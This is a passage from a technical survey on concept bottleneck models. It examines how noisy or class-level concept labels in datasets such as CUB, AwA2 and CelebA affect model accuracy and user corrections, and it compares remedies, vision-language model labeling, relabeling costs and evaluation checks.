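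|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| Stochastic CBM | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Latent class CBM | 82.3% | 93.7% |

The latent class CBM does no better than the others if it treats every answer as correct. Its advantage comes from weighing each answer against the rest. The hard CBM performs worse when it accounts for mistakes, because its only way to do this is to replace 1 with 0.8 and 0 with 0.2. Collins and colleagues had a similar problem with "probably".

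The average gives little weight to the first few corrections, because most of the 113 steps come after a real person would have stopped. With a flawless expert, the hard CBM averages 96.0%, but it starts at 67.3% and is still at 76.8% after five corrections. With the same expert, the latent class CBM has a large lead early on, reaching 96.9% after five corrections.

Class-level labels also make the task unusually easy for this model. Suppose two species differ in 17 of the 112 concepts, and a user answers every question with a 20% error rate. The wrong species fits the answers better only if at least nine of the answers about those 17 concepts are wrong, which happens about 0.3% of the time. The fixed lists work like an error-correcting code, which uses extra symbols to recover a damaged message.

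Park's model appears to have learned these lists. It has 200 latent classes, as many as there are species, though some classes combine several similar species. On a typical test photograph, it assigns about 30% probability to the exact combination of all 112 labels, while the hard CBM assigns less than one in ten million. This is possible only because the labels occur in so few combinations. On CIFAR-10, where a vision-language model labeled each image separately, the latent class CBM's lead with 20% wrong answers shrinks from almost ten points to less than two (78.5% against 76.9%).

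An error rate of 20% is realistic in one respect, since the workers' answers contradict the class-level labels in about 18% of cases. But the simulated mistakes are independent, and Park gives the model their exact rate. Real users share mistakes, such as avoiding the word "buff", and correct answers to the other questions may not reveal them. A system would also have to estimate how reliable each user is. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) approaches this with learning to defer, which trains a model together with a fixed, fallible expert so that the model learns when to rely on the expert rather than itself.

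### What people do when they can correct a model

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts and lay people could change a model's concepts themselves. Both groups made fewer changes as the study went on. They may have learned how the model behaved and no longer needed to try things out, or the novelty may have worn off. Lay people still made more changes when the model predicted concepts incorrectly, which suggests that they had not simply lost interest.

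Nearly 75% of the changes that lay people made to accurate models switched a concept on or off. The study interprets this as a way of learning how the model works, because these participants also became better at recalling the concepts. The simulations don't include this kind of exploration, since every simulated change is an attempt to enter the right value.

Participants also reported that they gave little weight to the model's predictions and preferred their own judgment. A correction that improves the model's answer may therefore have little effect on the person's decision. The study did not examine how the interface's design affected people's willingness to intervene, so a different design might have produced more or fewer corrections.

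## Do other image datasets have the same problem?

*Measuring What Matters* covers 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020, and 72 of them used CUB. AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, appeared in 22 papers and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, in 21. These datasets and several medical ones also have problems with their labels, though not always the same ones as CUB.

| Dataset | Who labeled it | What each label describes | People per label | What is known about errors |
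|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | crowdworkers | one photograph, usually converted to a species label | 1 | about 18% of answers contradict the species label |
| AwA2 (animals) | human raters | a species | – | no labels for single photographs to compare with |
| OAI (knee X-rays) | radiologists | one knee at one visit | 1 for eight of the ten concepts, 2 for the others | unassessed findings count as absent |
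| SkinCon (skin disease) | dermatology experts | one photograph | – | noisy and subjective, no error rate |
| CelebA (faces) | a labeling company | one photograph | – | up to 57% of an attribute's "present" labels are wrong |
| WBCAtt (white blood cells) | pathology experts | one cell image | – | no error rate |

(A dash means that the studies discussed here give no number.)

### AwA2 has only class-level labels

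AwA2 contains 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 yes-or-no attributes such as "stripes". Every photograph of a zebra has the same 85 labels, even if tall grass hides the stripes. In CUB, photographs of the same species share identical labels only after majority voting, and researchers can go back to the workers' answers to see what the vote changed. To check AwA2's labels against individual photographs, they would have to label the photographs themselves.

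As on CUB, a model can name the class well while describing it badly. Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, used CLIP, a vision-language model, to score every attribute in each photograph, and trained a linear classifier on the scores. It named 90.1% of the AwA2 animals correctly, but concept accuracy was only 49.0%. The figures for CUB were 75.8% and 24.4%. (Like the agreement figure for ChatGPT's labels, this concept accuracy probably counts only attributes that should be present.)

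Selvaraj and colleagues describe the concepts in all their datasets, including CUB, as defined by experts. In CUB, experts may have defined the list of attributes, but they did not assign the labels.

### Why AwA2 tolerates more noise

Park and colleagues flipped AwA2's concept labels at random, as they had done with CUB's. The table shows their results for independently trained CBMs.

| Labels flipped | AwA2 task accuracy | AwA2 concept accuracy | Wrong AwA2 concepts per photograph (of 85) | CUB task accuracy |
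|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.5% | 78.5% | 18.3 | 74.3% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 78.4% | 18.4 | 57.7% |
| 20% | 82.3% | 78.1% | 18.6 | 50.4% |
| 30% | 77.1% | 77.3% | 19.3 | 23.3% |
| 40% | 41.9% | 75.3% | 21.0 | 4.0% |

With 30% of the labels flipped, the AwA2 model loses about 9 points of task accuracy and the CUB model loses 51. At 40%, the AwA2 model also does badly, but its task accuracy is still ten times the CUB model's.

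AwA2 has 50 classes to CUB's 200, and most of its animals look less alike than two sparrows do. Identifying a class takes about 5.6 bits of information (log₂ 50) in AwA2, compared with 7.6 bits in CUB. AwA2's 85 attributes therefore probably contain more spare information. Suppose a model gets each attribute wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The wrong animal then fits the predictions better than the right one in about 6% of cases if the two differ in five attributes, and in about 0.04% of cases if they differ in 25.

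The number of photographs may matter even more. AwA2 has about 750 per animal, while CUB has about 60 per species and uses half of them for training. If 40% of labels are flipped, a majority vote among a class's training photographs is wrong 9.7% of the time with 30 photographs, as in CUB, and about 0.02% of the time with 300. A network trained on these labels benefits from similar averaging.

The concept accuracies support this explanation. Redundant information in the attributes mainly protects the step from concepts to class, yet on AwA2 the concept predictions themselves hardly got worse until 40% of the labels were wrong. On CUB, concept accuracy fell from 96.5% to 89.1% when 30% of the labels were flipped.

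The AwA2 concept accuracy of 78.5% with clean labels is hard to explain. A model that recognized 86.5% of the animals and copied out their attribute lists would have a concept accuracy of at least 86.5%, even if it got every attribute wrong for the remaining animals. The model is therefore not simply copying lists, but the reason for its many concept errors is unclear, which makes the comparison with CUB less secure.

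The training scheme also makes a large difference. At 40% flips, sequential training reaches 70.1% task accuracy, while independent training reaches 41.9% with the same concept predictor, so much of the lost accuracy comes from the label predictor. Joint training reaches 81.7%, but its concept accuracy falls to 57.4%, almost the same as the 57.3% that Park and colleagues found on CUB. Under joint training, then, noise harms class predictions less on AwA2 than on CUB, but the concepts shown to a user are no more accurate.

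### Do expert labels solve the problem?

The knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues used come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a long-term study of people who have knee arthritis or are at risk of it. Two radiologists graded how severe the arthritis was in each X-ray. If they disagreed about whether the grade was below 2, or about the direction of change between visits, a third radiologist read the X-ray. If the third reading matched neither of the first two, all three met to agree on a grade. For smaller disagreements, the more senior radiologist's grade counted.

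Two radiologists also assessed joint space narrowing, which covers two of the ten concepts. A single radiologist assessed the other eight, which describe bone spurs and hardened bone. Most OAI concepts therefore have the same weakness as the CUB attributes, with only one person's answer for each image. A radiologist is less likely than a crowdworker to misunderstand the terms, but we can't estimate the remaining errors without second readings.

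Another weakness is that findings nobody assessed are recorded as zeros. This applies to every participant who never reached grade 2 in either knee, so these zeros reflect the patient's grades rather than the X-ray. The findings therefore can't separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, which is why Koh and colleagues merged the two grades. Like CUB's class-level labels, the zeros are assigned by category and may be wrong about a particular knee.

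SkinCon provides 48 concepts, such as "plaque", for 3,230 photographs of skin disease. Many of these concepts are rare, and Shin and colleagues used only the 22 that occur in at least 50 photographs (1.5% of the total). In their jointly trained models, correcting the concepts didn't help at any of the four concept-label weights they tried, from 0.01 to 5. *Measuring What Matters* lists SkinCon's labels as noisy and its concepts as subjective.

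WBCAtt provides attribute labels for images of white blood cells. Selvaraj and colleagues found that an ordinary image network predicted these attributes with 66.1% accuracy, while a medical vision-language model without further training reached 42.6%. We can't judge the quality of the labels from these scores, because inconsistent labels and attributes that are hard to see would both lower them. Checking the labels would require a second expert to label the same cells.

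### What audits of CelebA found

Audits of CelebA give much more direct evidence of how human labels go wrong. The dataset has labels for 40 attributes on each of its 202,599 photographs. Its creators say that a professional company did the labeling, but they don't explain how it was done.

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) first asked two people to label the same 1,000 photographs independently. The two labelers agreed on at least 95% of the photographs for only 12 of the 40 attributes. For high cheekbones, pointy nose and oval face, they agreed about half the time, as would be expected from random guessing. They disagreed even about "eyeglasses" in three photographs, all of people with glasses pushed up onto their heads.

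The second check used 5,068 pairs of photographs that show the same image of a face, perhaps with different editing. Both copies should have the same labels. Wu and colleagues compared the share of pairs with conflicting labels, D, with the share expected from random labeling:

inconsistency = D / (2p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of photographs with the attribute. The result is 0 for perfectly consistent labels and 1 for random ones. For "pointy nose", 17% of the pairs conflict and p is 0.28, which gives 0.42.

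In the third check, two people labeled at least 500 photographs for each original value of the 12 most consistent attributes and settled their disagreements. The last two columns of the table show how often the original labels differed from the labels they agreed on.

| Attribute | Disagreements in 1,000 photographs | Inconsistency between copies | Wrong "present" labels | Wrong "absent" labels |
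|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 0.02 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Goatee | 16 | 0.13 | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 0.07 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| Bald | 18 | 0.08 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| No beard | 34 | 0.08 | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Pointy nose | 490 | 0.42 | – | – |
| High cheekbones | 512 | 0.14 | – | – |

Consistent labels can still be poor evidence, as with CelebA's "high cheekbones" attribute. Its labels are fairly consistent between copies of the same image, but two people with no shared definition agreed no better than chance. One explanation is that the same employee labeled both copies by a personal standard. A model could learn that standard and score well, although another person would often disagree about the same face.

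The goatee and baldness results show the opposite problem, because people can agree on these attributes but the published labels are often wrong. In the duplicate pairs, about 6% of the photographs are labeled "goatee". At the measured error rates, about 95% of all goatee labels are correct, even though most of the "present" labels are wrong. CUB's "present" labels are also less reliable than its "absent" ones. "No beard" fits this pattern too, because its "absent" label means that the person has a beard.

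Some of the errors depend on which version of the photograph people saw. The auditors looked at cropped faces, while the company may have worked from full photographs. This could explain much of the 55.8% error rate for "wearing necklace", since cropping can remove the necklace. Some labels are impossible to assign, for example when a microphone covers the mouth. Wu and colleagues found 797 photographs in which they couldn't tell whether the mouth was open. That is only 0.4% of the dataset, but they examined less than a third of it by hand.

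*MAAD-Face* (2020) reports that 85% of CelebA's labels are correct overall. According to Wu and colleagues, an earlier check of this kind used 50 "present" and 50 "absent" labels for each attribute and found most mistakes among the "present" ones. If the 85% comes from such a balanced sample, the share of correct labels in the full dataset is probably higher, because most attributes are absent from most faces.

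### Benchmarks with known concepts

An audit can only compare one person's judgment with another's. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this limitation by generating images from their concepts. One program draws fictional robots from a list of body parts and assigns each robot to one of two types by a known rule. The concept labels are correct by construction, and researchers can add errors, delete labels or leave out a concept to see the effect.

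In one experiment, the robots had ten foot shapes, of which only six appeared in training. The rule depends on whether the feet are pointy or flat. One CBM had a concept for this distinction, while another had a separate concept for each of the six familiar shapes. An ordinary network was right 88% of the time. After a flawless expert corrected every concept, the first CBM reached 92.0% and the second 85.7%. The second was right for 92% of robots with familiar feet but 77% of those with new ones, because none of its foot concepts applied to them. On CUB, a similar loss could come from wrong labels, hidden parts or missing concepts such as "red breast". Here the two groups of robots differ only in whether the second CBM has a concept for their feet.

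Another experiment shows that a single error rate isn't enough to judge a set of labels. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's corrections gave the CBM 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, but the language model's gave it only 11%. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly across the concepts, while the language model did no better than guessing on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only the answers about knees, the language model's corrections helped more than the expert's.

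These benchmarks can't show how common such faults are in photographs. The robots are drawings 32 pixels wide, built from a fixed set of shapes, so they don't reproduce problems such as people disagreeing about whether a belly is buff or a branch hiding a foot. The paper presents the benchmarks as a way to diagnose models rather than rank them, and warns that accuracy may be lower on real tasks. Generated photographs such as those in SUB are more realistic, but people have to check whether each attribute came out as intended.

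*Measuring What Matters* also includes a small test on CUB, using the original image-level labels for all 312 attributes and 25 of the species. Correcting every concept raised a CBM's accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%, but correcting at most ten raised it only to 42.5%. Shin and colleagues found much less benefit from image-level corrections on the full dataset. The two results are compatible because 25 species are easier to tell apart than 200 and the newer figures come from a single training run.

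### Which faults belong to CUB?

Some of CUB's faults come from decisions that another project could make differently: one untrained worker per question, near-synonyms among the options, no separate value for hidden parts, and no published record of who gave which answer. OAI, for example, had a second radiologist read at least some of its concepts. CUB also divides its photographs among 200 similar species, which leaves few examples of each to average out random errors. Later researchers chose to give every member of a class the same labels. AwA2 has the same fault, but fixing it there would require new labels.

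Better-organized labeling would reduce the other faults but not remove them. Any photograph can hide the part a label describes. "Present" labels for rare attributes tend to be the least reliable, even if the labelers are careful. Many attributes also vary by degree, so people differ on when to mark them as present. Asking more people about cheekbones or buff-colored bellies would show how much they disagree, but it wouldn't establish a single correct answer.

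## What can improve the labels or make models less dependent on them?

New labels cost money, so most proposed remedies keep the existing labels and change how a model learns from them. Researchers can also get concept labels from a vision-language model (VLM) instead of from people. Other options are to collect human labels again, more carefully, and to evaluate models in ways that depend less on any one set of labels.

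### Sharpness-aware minimization

Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the training loss L small. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights whose loss stays small even after a slight shift ε in any direction:

minimize over w: the maximum of L(w + ε) over all shifts with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

ρ sets how large the shift can be. At each step, SAM estimates the most harmful shift as ε = ρ · ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖, where the gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then calculates the gradient again at w + ε and uses that to update w. Calculating the second gradient roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

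Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.10 that jumps to 0.50 after a small shift, while another has a loss of 0.12 that rises only to 0.15. Ordinary training favors the first set, while SAM favors the second. To memorize a wrong label, a network often needs weights finely tuned to one photograph, and a small shift would disrupt that fit, so SAM should discourage this kind of memorizing.

Park and colleagues tried SAM on the independently trained CBMs whose concept labels they had flipped. The table's last two columns show how many points of task accuracy each model loses compared with the same kind of model trained on unflipped labels.

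| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | SAM | Points lost, ordinary | Points lost, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 79.0% | – | – |
| 10% | 57.7% | 61.8% | 16.6 | 17.2 |
| 20% | 50.4% | 54.2% | 24.0 | 24.8 |
| 30% | 23.3% | 28.5% | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| 40% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 70.3 | 74.0 |

With 20% of the labels flipped, SAM recovers 3.9 of the 24 lost points, or about 16%. But it also adds 4.7 points when no labels are flipped, so a model trained with SAM loses about as many points from the flips as one trained without it. SAM improves this CBM, but these figures don't show that it protects the model from wrong labels in particular.

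Park and colleagues found that SAM raised accuracy on the concepts that suffer most from the flips by about four points, at both 20% and 40% flips. It left the other concepts almost unchanged, but those were already about 99% accurate and had little room to improve.

The gain also depends on tuning. In a separate comparison, for which the team searched different settings, SAM reached 67.7% with 10% of the labels flipped and 50.4% with 20% flipped. The 50.4% is no better than the result of ordinary training in the main experiment. Two older methods for noisy labels did slightly worse with 20% flipped. Label smoothing, which replaces targets of 0 and 1 with less extreme values, reached 46.8%, and symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a loss term less sensitive to wrong labels, reached 48.0%.

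Simpler changes recover more. With 20% of the labels flipped, sequential training reaches 59.3% using the same concept predictor without SAM, and a second majority vote would undo nearly all the flips.

### Treating a label as better, not as correct

The standard concept loss treats every label as correct. Penaloza and colleagues proposed Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), which requires only that the label be better than an alternative. They adapted it from direct preference optimization, a method that trains language models on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. CUB has no such pairs, so CPO always uses the dataset's label as the preferred answer and samples the other answer from the model's own prediction. If the model gives "black wing" a probability of 0.7, the sampled answer is "present" 70% of the time.

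The loss is

−log σ( log [π(c | x) / π₀(c | x)] − log [π(c′ | x) / π₀(c′ | x)] ),

where c is the label, c′ is the drawn answer, and π is the probability that the model assigns to each. The prior π₀ can express earlier knowledge, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. In most of the experiments the prior treats both answers as equally likely, so it cancels out.

For a single concept, let p be the probability that the model gives to the label. If the drawn answer matches the label, the loss is constant and the model learns nothing. If they differ, the loss is −log p, the same as the standard loss. The model therefore learns from a label only when its own drawn answer contradicts it, which happens with probability 1 − p. The average size of an update is

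- standard loss: 1 − p
- CPO: (1 − p)².

Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort CPO's updates less than those of the standard loss, but CPO makes all updates smaller, including those from correct labels. Suppose a model gives a correct label a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. With the standard loss, the updates are 0.1 and 0.9, so the wrong label has 9 times the influence of the correct one. With CPO, they are 0.01 and 0.81, so it has 81 times the influence. The theorem would also hold for the standard loss multiplied by a small constant, so it doesn't explain why CPO should cope better with noise.

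The formula implies that CPO produces less confident scores than the standard loss. Suppose that among birds that look alike, 80% have the label "present" and 20% "absent". The standard loss is lowest at a score of 0.8. CPO's updates balance at the score p where 0.8 · (1 − p)² = 0.2 · p², which gives p = 2/3. The updates also shrink quickly once the score is close to the label, which may make the model less likely to memorize each label exactly.

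In one example, Penaloza and colleagues took a photograph of a bird with white underparts and then covered the bird. The standard CBM's score for "white underparts" fell from 1.00 to 0.01, a confident "absent". The CPO model's score fell from 0.71 to 0.53, which is close to "can't tell" and a better answer when the part is hidden.

On CUB with its usual labels, CPO raised a jointly trained CBM's task accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0% and its concept AUC from 0.94 to 0.95. The team suggests that CPO helps even with these labels because random cropping during training makes some of them wrong. On CelebA, task accuracy rose from 28.3% to 31.0%, but concept AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.86.

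The prior becomes useful when new labels arrive after training, for example from users' corrections. Penaloza and colleagues trained a CBM on a quarter of the CUB training data, then updated it using only the concept labels from the rest. Without a prior, CPO did worse with all the concept labels than with half of them. Using the earlier model as the prior solved this, probably because it kept the concept scores close to those the label predictor had learned to use.

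### Weighting doubtful labels or leaving them out

CUB's certainty scores offer a simple way to reduce the influence of doubtful answers. When Saralajew and colleagues trained their patch model on image-level labels, they multiplied the loss for each label by a weight:

| Worker's rating | Weight |
|---|---|
| Definitely | 1 |
| Probably | 0.75 |
| Guessing | 0.4 |
| Not visible | 0.1 |

They used these weights throughout their image-level training of that model, so the results don't show how much the weighting itself helps. The agreement rates suggest it can't help much. Answers rated "definitely" match the class-level labels 84% of the time, and the rest match about 80%. In a vote among independent answers, the best weight for an answer with error rate e is proportional to ln((1 − e) / e). This gives 1.66 for the "definitely" answers and 1.39 for the rest, so on average a less confident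 answer should get about 84% of the weight of a confident one. This calculation is rough because it assumes the class-level labels are correct.

Labels for hidden parts are different, because the photograph contains no evidence for them. Giving these labels a weight of 0 would remove them from training. Ngo and colleagues' experiment with computer-drawn birds supports doing this, since their models made errors much less often when trained only on visible parts.

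Park randomly deleted class-level CUB labels from the training data to test how well models perform when labels are missing. The latent class CBM and the other models all leave the missing concepts out of their loss. The table shows task accuracy.

| Labels missing | Soft CBM | Stochastic CBM | Latent class CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| 30% | 67.4% | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| 50% | 66.6% | 69.1% | 70.8% |
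| 70% | 65.3% | 67.3% | 65.6% |

Even the ordinary soft CBM loses only about two points when 70% of the labels are removed. Class-level labels make this easy because every photograph of a species has the same list. Park trained on about 24 photographs per species, so about seven copies of each label remain. The chance of losing all 24 copies of a label is 0.7²⁴, or about 0.02%. Image-level labels have no such copies, and a model trained on them would probably lose more. Hidden parts are also not missing at random. If nearly all photographs of a duck show it swimming, leaving out the hidden parts removes almost all the label information about its legs.

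Some models represent uncertainty about the concepts. Penaloza and colleagues tested a jointly trained ProbCBM, which describes each concept by a distribution. With the usual labels, it reached 76.6% accuracy on CUB, barely more than the standard CBM's 75.3%, and it also lost a lot of accuracy when they flipped labels. When Park and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, the stochastic CBM had a concept accuracy of 83.2% and a CEM had 79.2%, compared with about 80% for always answering "absent".

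*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* changes the label predictor instead. It learns one list of zeros and ones for each class and measures how far a photograph's concept scores are from each list:

distance = |ĉ₁ − p₁| + |ĉ₂ − p₂| + … ,

where ĉ is the predicted score and p the entry in the list. The model names every class within a cutoff distance. Calibration photographs set the cutoff so that the right class is among those named in, for example, at least 90% of cases, provided that new photographs resemble the calibration ones. An ambiguous bird may get several names, and a bird whose concepts fit no list gets none. The guarantee covers only the class, so the concepts can still be wrong.

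### How much do these methods recover?

A method may raise accuracy on noisy labels simply because it trains better models on any labels. To separate this general improvement from robustness to label noise, the table compares each method's gain in task accuracy on the usual CUB labels with its gain on damaged ones.

| Method | Compared with | Damage to the labels | Gain, usual labels | Gain, damaged labels |
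|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | ordinary independent CBM | 20% flipped | +4.7 | +3.9 |
| CPO | ordinary joint CBM | flips based on certainty scores | +4.7 | +6.0 |
| CPO | ordinary CEM | flips based on certainty scores | +0.7 | +5.3 |
| Latent class CBM | soft CBM | 50% missing | +4.8 | +4.2 |
| Latent class CBM | soft CBM | 70% missing | +4.8 | +0.3 |

Only CPO helps more when the labels are damaged, and the difference is clear only for the CEM. The standard CEM loses 9.6 points to the certainty-based flips, and CPO recovers 5.3 of them. This figure is uncertain because the standard CEM's accuracy on the damaged labels varied by about five points between runs. The standard CBM loses only two points, and CPO more than makes up the loss, but most of that gain is unrelated to the added noise.

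All of these experiments start from class-level labels and test on them. They show that a method helps the model recover each species' list of attributes, but they don't show that the model's prediction of "white belly" then depends on the belly in the image.

### How a vision-language model labels a photograph

Some VLMs, such as CLIP, convert an image and a phrase into two vectors and compare them. CLIP learned from captioned images to give matching pairs similar vectors. The score for concept j is the cosine of the angle between them:

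cⱼ = cos(image vector, vector for the phrase "white belly").

CLIP scores how well an image matches each concept instead of giving a yes-or-no label. A label-free CBM trains its concept predictor to reproduce these scores. LaBo ("language in a bottle") skips the concept predictor and passes the scores directly to the label predictor, so CLIP has to process every new image.

Other VLMs can label a photograph by answering questions such as whether the bird has a white belly, with each answer recorded as 0 or 1. Asking about 112 concepts in each of 11,788 photographs takes about 1.3 million questions. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects matching a phrase, also draws a box around whatever it finds. Vision-language-guided CBMs (VLG-CBMs) use these boxes to discard poor detections, and can train on the cut-out regions so that their concept predictions depend less on the background.

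Selvaraj and colleagues found that CLIP's concept scores could identify species well while describing the birds badly. In 2024, they used a small number of human concept labels to bring the scores closer to what people mean by each concept.

### Are the labels from VLMs good enough?

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on VLM labels with a CBM trained on human ones. Every model used the same list of concepts, which for CUB was the usual 112, though such projects often also use a language model to choose the concepts. In the table, precision is the share of the VLM's "present" labels that match the human ones, and recall is the share of human "present" labels that match the VLM's. The F1 score measures species prediction, and the last two columns describe the concepts each model learned.

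| Labels from | Model | Precision | Recall | Species F1 | Concept AUC | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | CBM | – | – | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Grounding DINO | VLG-CBM | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| LLaVA-Phi3, a small VLM that answers questions | CBM | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| CLIP | label-free CBM | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| CLIP | LaBo | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

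The label-free CBM predicts species almost as well as the CBM with human labels, although its concepts are much worse. Among the three VLM-based models with their own image network, species prediction improves as the concepts get worse. This is possible because those networks had already been trained on CUB before the concept training began. LaBo has no such network, and its species F1 is 0.27, so much of the other models' success at predicting species probably comes from that earlier training.

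The AUC values are puzzling. Guessing gives 0.5, so 0.25 would mean that a model usually ranks absent concepts above present ones. Bad labels alone don't easily explain that, especially for LLaVA-Phi3, whose "present" labels were 92% correct by the human standard. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the exact values.

Disentanglement measures whether each learned concept carries information about only one human concept. Debole and colleagues train a classifier to predict the human concepts from the learned ones. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of learned concept i's usefulness that goes toward predicting human concept j. Its score is then

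Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · log_k Pᵢⱼ,

where k is the number of concepts. The score is 1 if the learned concept helps to predict only one human concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them.

The study also introduces a leakage score. To compute it, the study ranks the concepts from least to most correlated with the class, then trains one classifier on the predicted values of the first few concepts and another on their true labels. If the first classifier does better, the predictions must contain additional information about the class. The score is the average of the positive differences between the two classifiers as more concepts are added. On CUB, the CBM with human labels scored 0.10, and the models with VLM labels scored 0.01 to 0.02.

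Predicted concepts can hardly improve on class-level labels, so these low scores don't mean that the VLM labels produced cleaner concepts. Debole and colleagues also warn that a model that predicts classes poorly tends to show little leakage on this measure.

In the paper's analysis, concept accuracy and disentanglement are strongly correlated, and both are correlated with a third measure, which checks whether the learned concepts are correlated in ways that the human labels are not. Leakage is unrelated to disentanglement and to this third measure. The abstract is less specific, stating that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. For CBMs, the most important weak correlation is between class accuracy and concept quality.

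VLM labels can also make a model harder to correct. Park tested this on CIFAR-10 with concept labels from CLIP. The accuracy of a label-free CBM fell from 86.7% to 77.8% after 50 corrections, while that of a hard CBM trained on the same labels rose from 86.8% to 89.3%. The label-free CBM uses continuous scores, so a correction has to replace a score with a chosen number, which may be unlike the values the label predictor was trained on.

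The three labeling models date from between 2021 and 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what current multimodal models could do. Debole and colleagues expect larger models to give better labels, but at a higher cost. Someone who wants to use one should first test it on unusual birds. Bader and colleagues tested VLMs on SUB, which contains generated images of birds with one attribute changed. The best model scored 46.8%, while people scored 94.0%.

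### Grading new labels against old ones

Grounding DINO's precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.90 on CUB appear to be measured against the class-level labels. Against the same labels, the workers who looked at each photograph would have a precision of about 0.54 and a recall of about 0.70, based on the breakdown of their answers given earlier. A program that judges only the photograph shouldn't match the species' list so much better than people do, since the list includes parts that the photograph doesn't show. One possible explanation is that the program was prompted only with concepts from the list for the bird's own species, which would leave little room for false positives.

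Any new set of labels has the same problem if we measure its quality by agreement with the old labels, because a new labeler loses points for correcting a mistake and gains points for repeating one. Suppose the old labels are right 82% of the time. Labeler A is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the old labels' mistakes. A agrees with the old labels in 0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.18, or about 79% of cases. Labeler B is right 88% of the time, but all of its mistakes are also in the old labels, so it agrees with them in 82% + 12%, or 94% of cases, and ranks far above A despite being less accurate.

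A VLM could easily resemble labeler B. If it recognizes a Blue Jay and answers based on text about Blue Jays in its training data, it will report a blue crown even when a leaf covers the crown, and the class-level label will count this as correct. On CelebA, labels can have the opposite effect and count correct answers as wrong. The best precision Debole and colleagues found there was 0.69, but more than half of the photographs labeled "goatee" don't show one, so some of the disagreements are probably due to errors in the human labels.

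A fair test of the old and new labels needs some labels from a third source. Experts could judge a sample of photographs without seeing either set of labels. The sample should include cases where the two sets agree, because checking only the disagreements would miss every mistake they share. Another option is to use generated images of birds with known attributes, if people check the images.

### What it would cost to ask people again

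The test set is the best place to start relabeling, because better test labels would improve the evaluation of every model, including those trained on the old labels. CUB has 5,794 test photographs. At 7.64 seconds per question, one person's answers to all 28 questions take about 344 hours, and five people's answers take about 1,720 hours. At the $9 an hour that Collins and colleagues paid, this comes to about $15,500 before fees and bonuses. A random sample of 1,000 photographs would cost about $2,700 and be large enough to estimate most error rates.

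If each person errs independently 20% of the time, a majority vote of five people is wrong in about 6% of cases. For mistakes that most people share, such as avoiding the word "buff", labeled color samples, example pictures of each shape, or a small set of expert answers would help more than adding people.

The annotation form should record "not visible" as a separate value instead of a certainty rating attached to a 0 or 1. Researchers could then calculate concept accuracy on visible parts alone and check whether a model becomes less certain when a part is hidden. The published file should also keep every answer, with an anonymous ID for the worker who gave it. That would let others identify careless workers, distinguish a 3–2 vote from a unanimous one, and apply their own rule for combining the answers.

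The main objection to new labels is that results wouldn't be comparable with those in earlier papers. Researchers could report results on both sets for a while, since testing a finished model on a second set takes very little extra work. Another objection is that some questions have no single right answer. In those cases, the share of people who chose each option represents the answers more faithfully than a majority vote, and researchers can compare a model's score with that share.

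New test labels also do not change the training data. A CBM trained on class-level labels would still learn to predict a species' usual attributes, but its errors on unusual birds and hidden parts would now lower its score.

### What to report besides accuracy

Saralajew and colleagues argue that task and concept accuracy should play only a supporting role in evaluating a new CBM design, and that researchers shouldn't read much into small differences on CUB. Published results for the basic design support this view. The task accuracy of a CBM with the usual class-level labels ranges from 67.5% in Park's experiments to 80.1% for the joint model of Koh and colleagues, depending on the image network and the training settings. This difference of more than 12 points is over twice the gain from most of the remedies above.

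Their audit supplies a set of checks that researchers could report alongside accuracy.

| Check | What it can reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy of a probe on the concept scores | whether the displayed scores account for the model's predictions | a small gap can also come from differences in training |
| Species accuracy of a probe on the embeddings | information about the species that the user can't see | applies only to models with embeddings, such as CEMs |
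| Concept-only reference accuracy | how much task accuracy the human labels can explain | depends on how noisy the labels are |
| Localization | whether a score comes from the part that the concept names | needs scores that researchers can trace to a small area |
| Occlusion | whether a score changes when that part is hidden | hiding a part also changes the image in other ways |

The probes take little compute to fit. The reference accuracy needs no image model, but it does need image-level labels, which AwA2 lacks. Relabeling CUB would change the reference accuracy, so a paper should state which labels it used. Localization and occlusion require the positions of body parts, which CUB provides but another dataset might need new annotations for.

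Averages can hide failures in these checks too. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the named part, the large average drop in the patch model's scores came mainly from the head concepts. Researchers should therefore report occlusion results separately for each body part, alongside the results of blurring an unrelated part of similar size.
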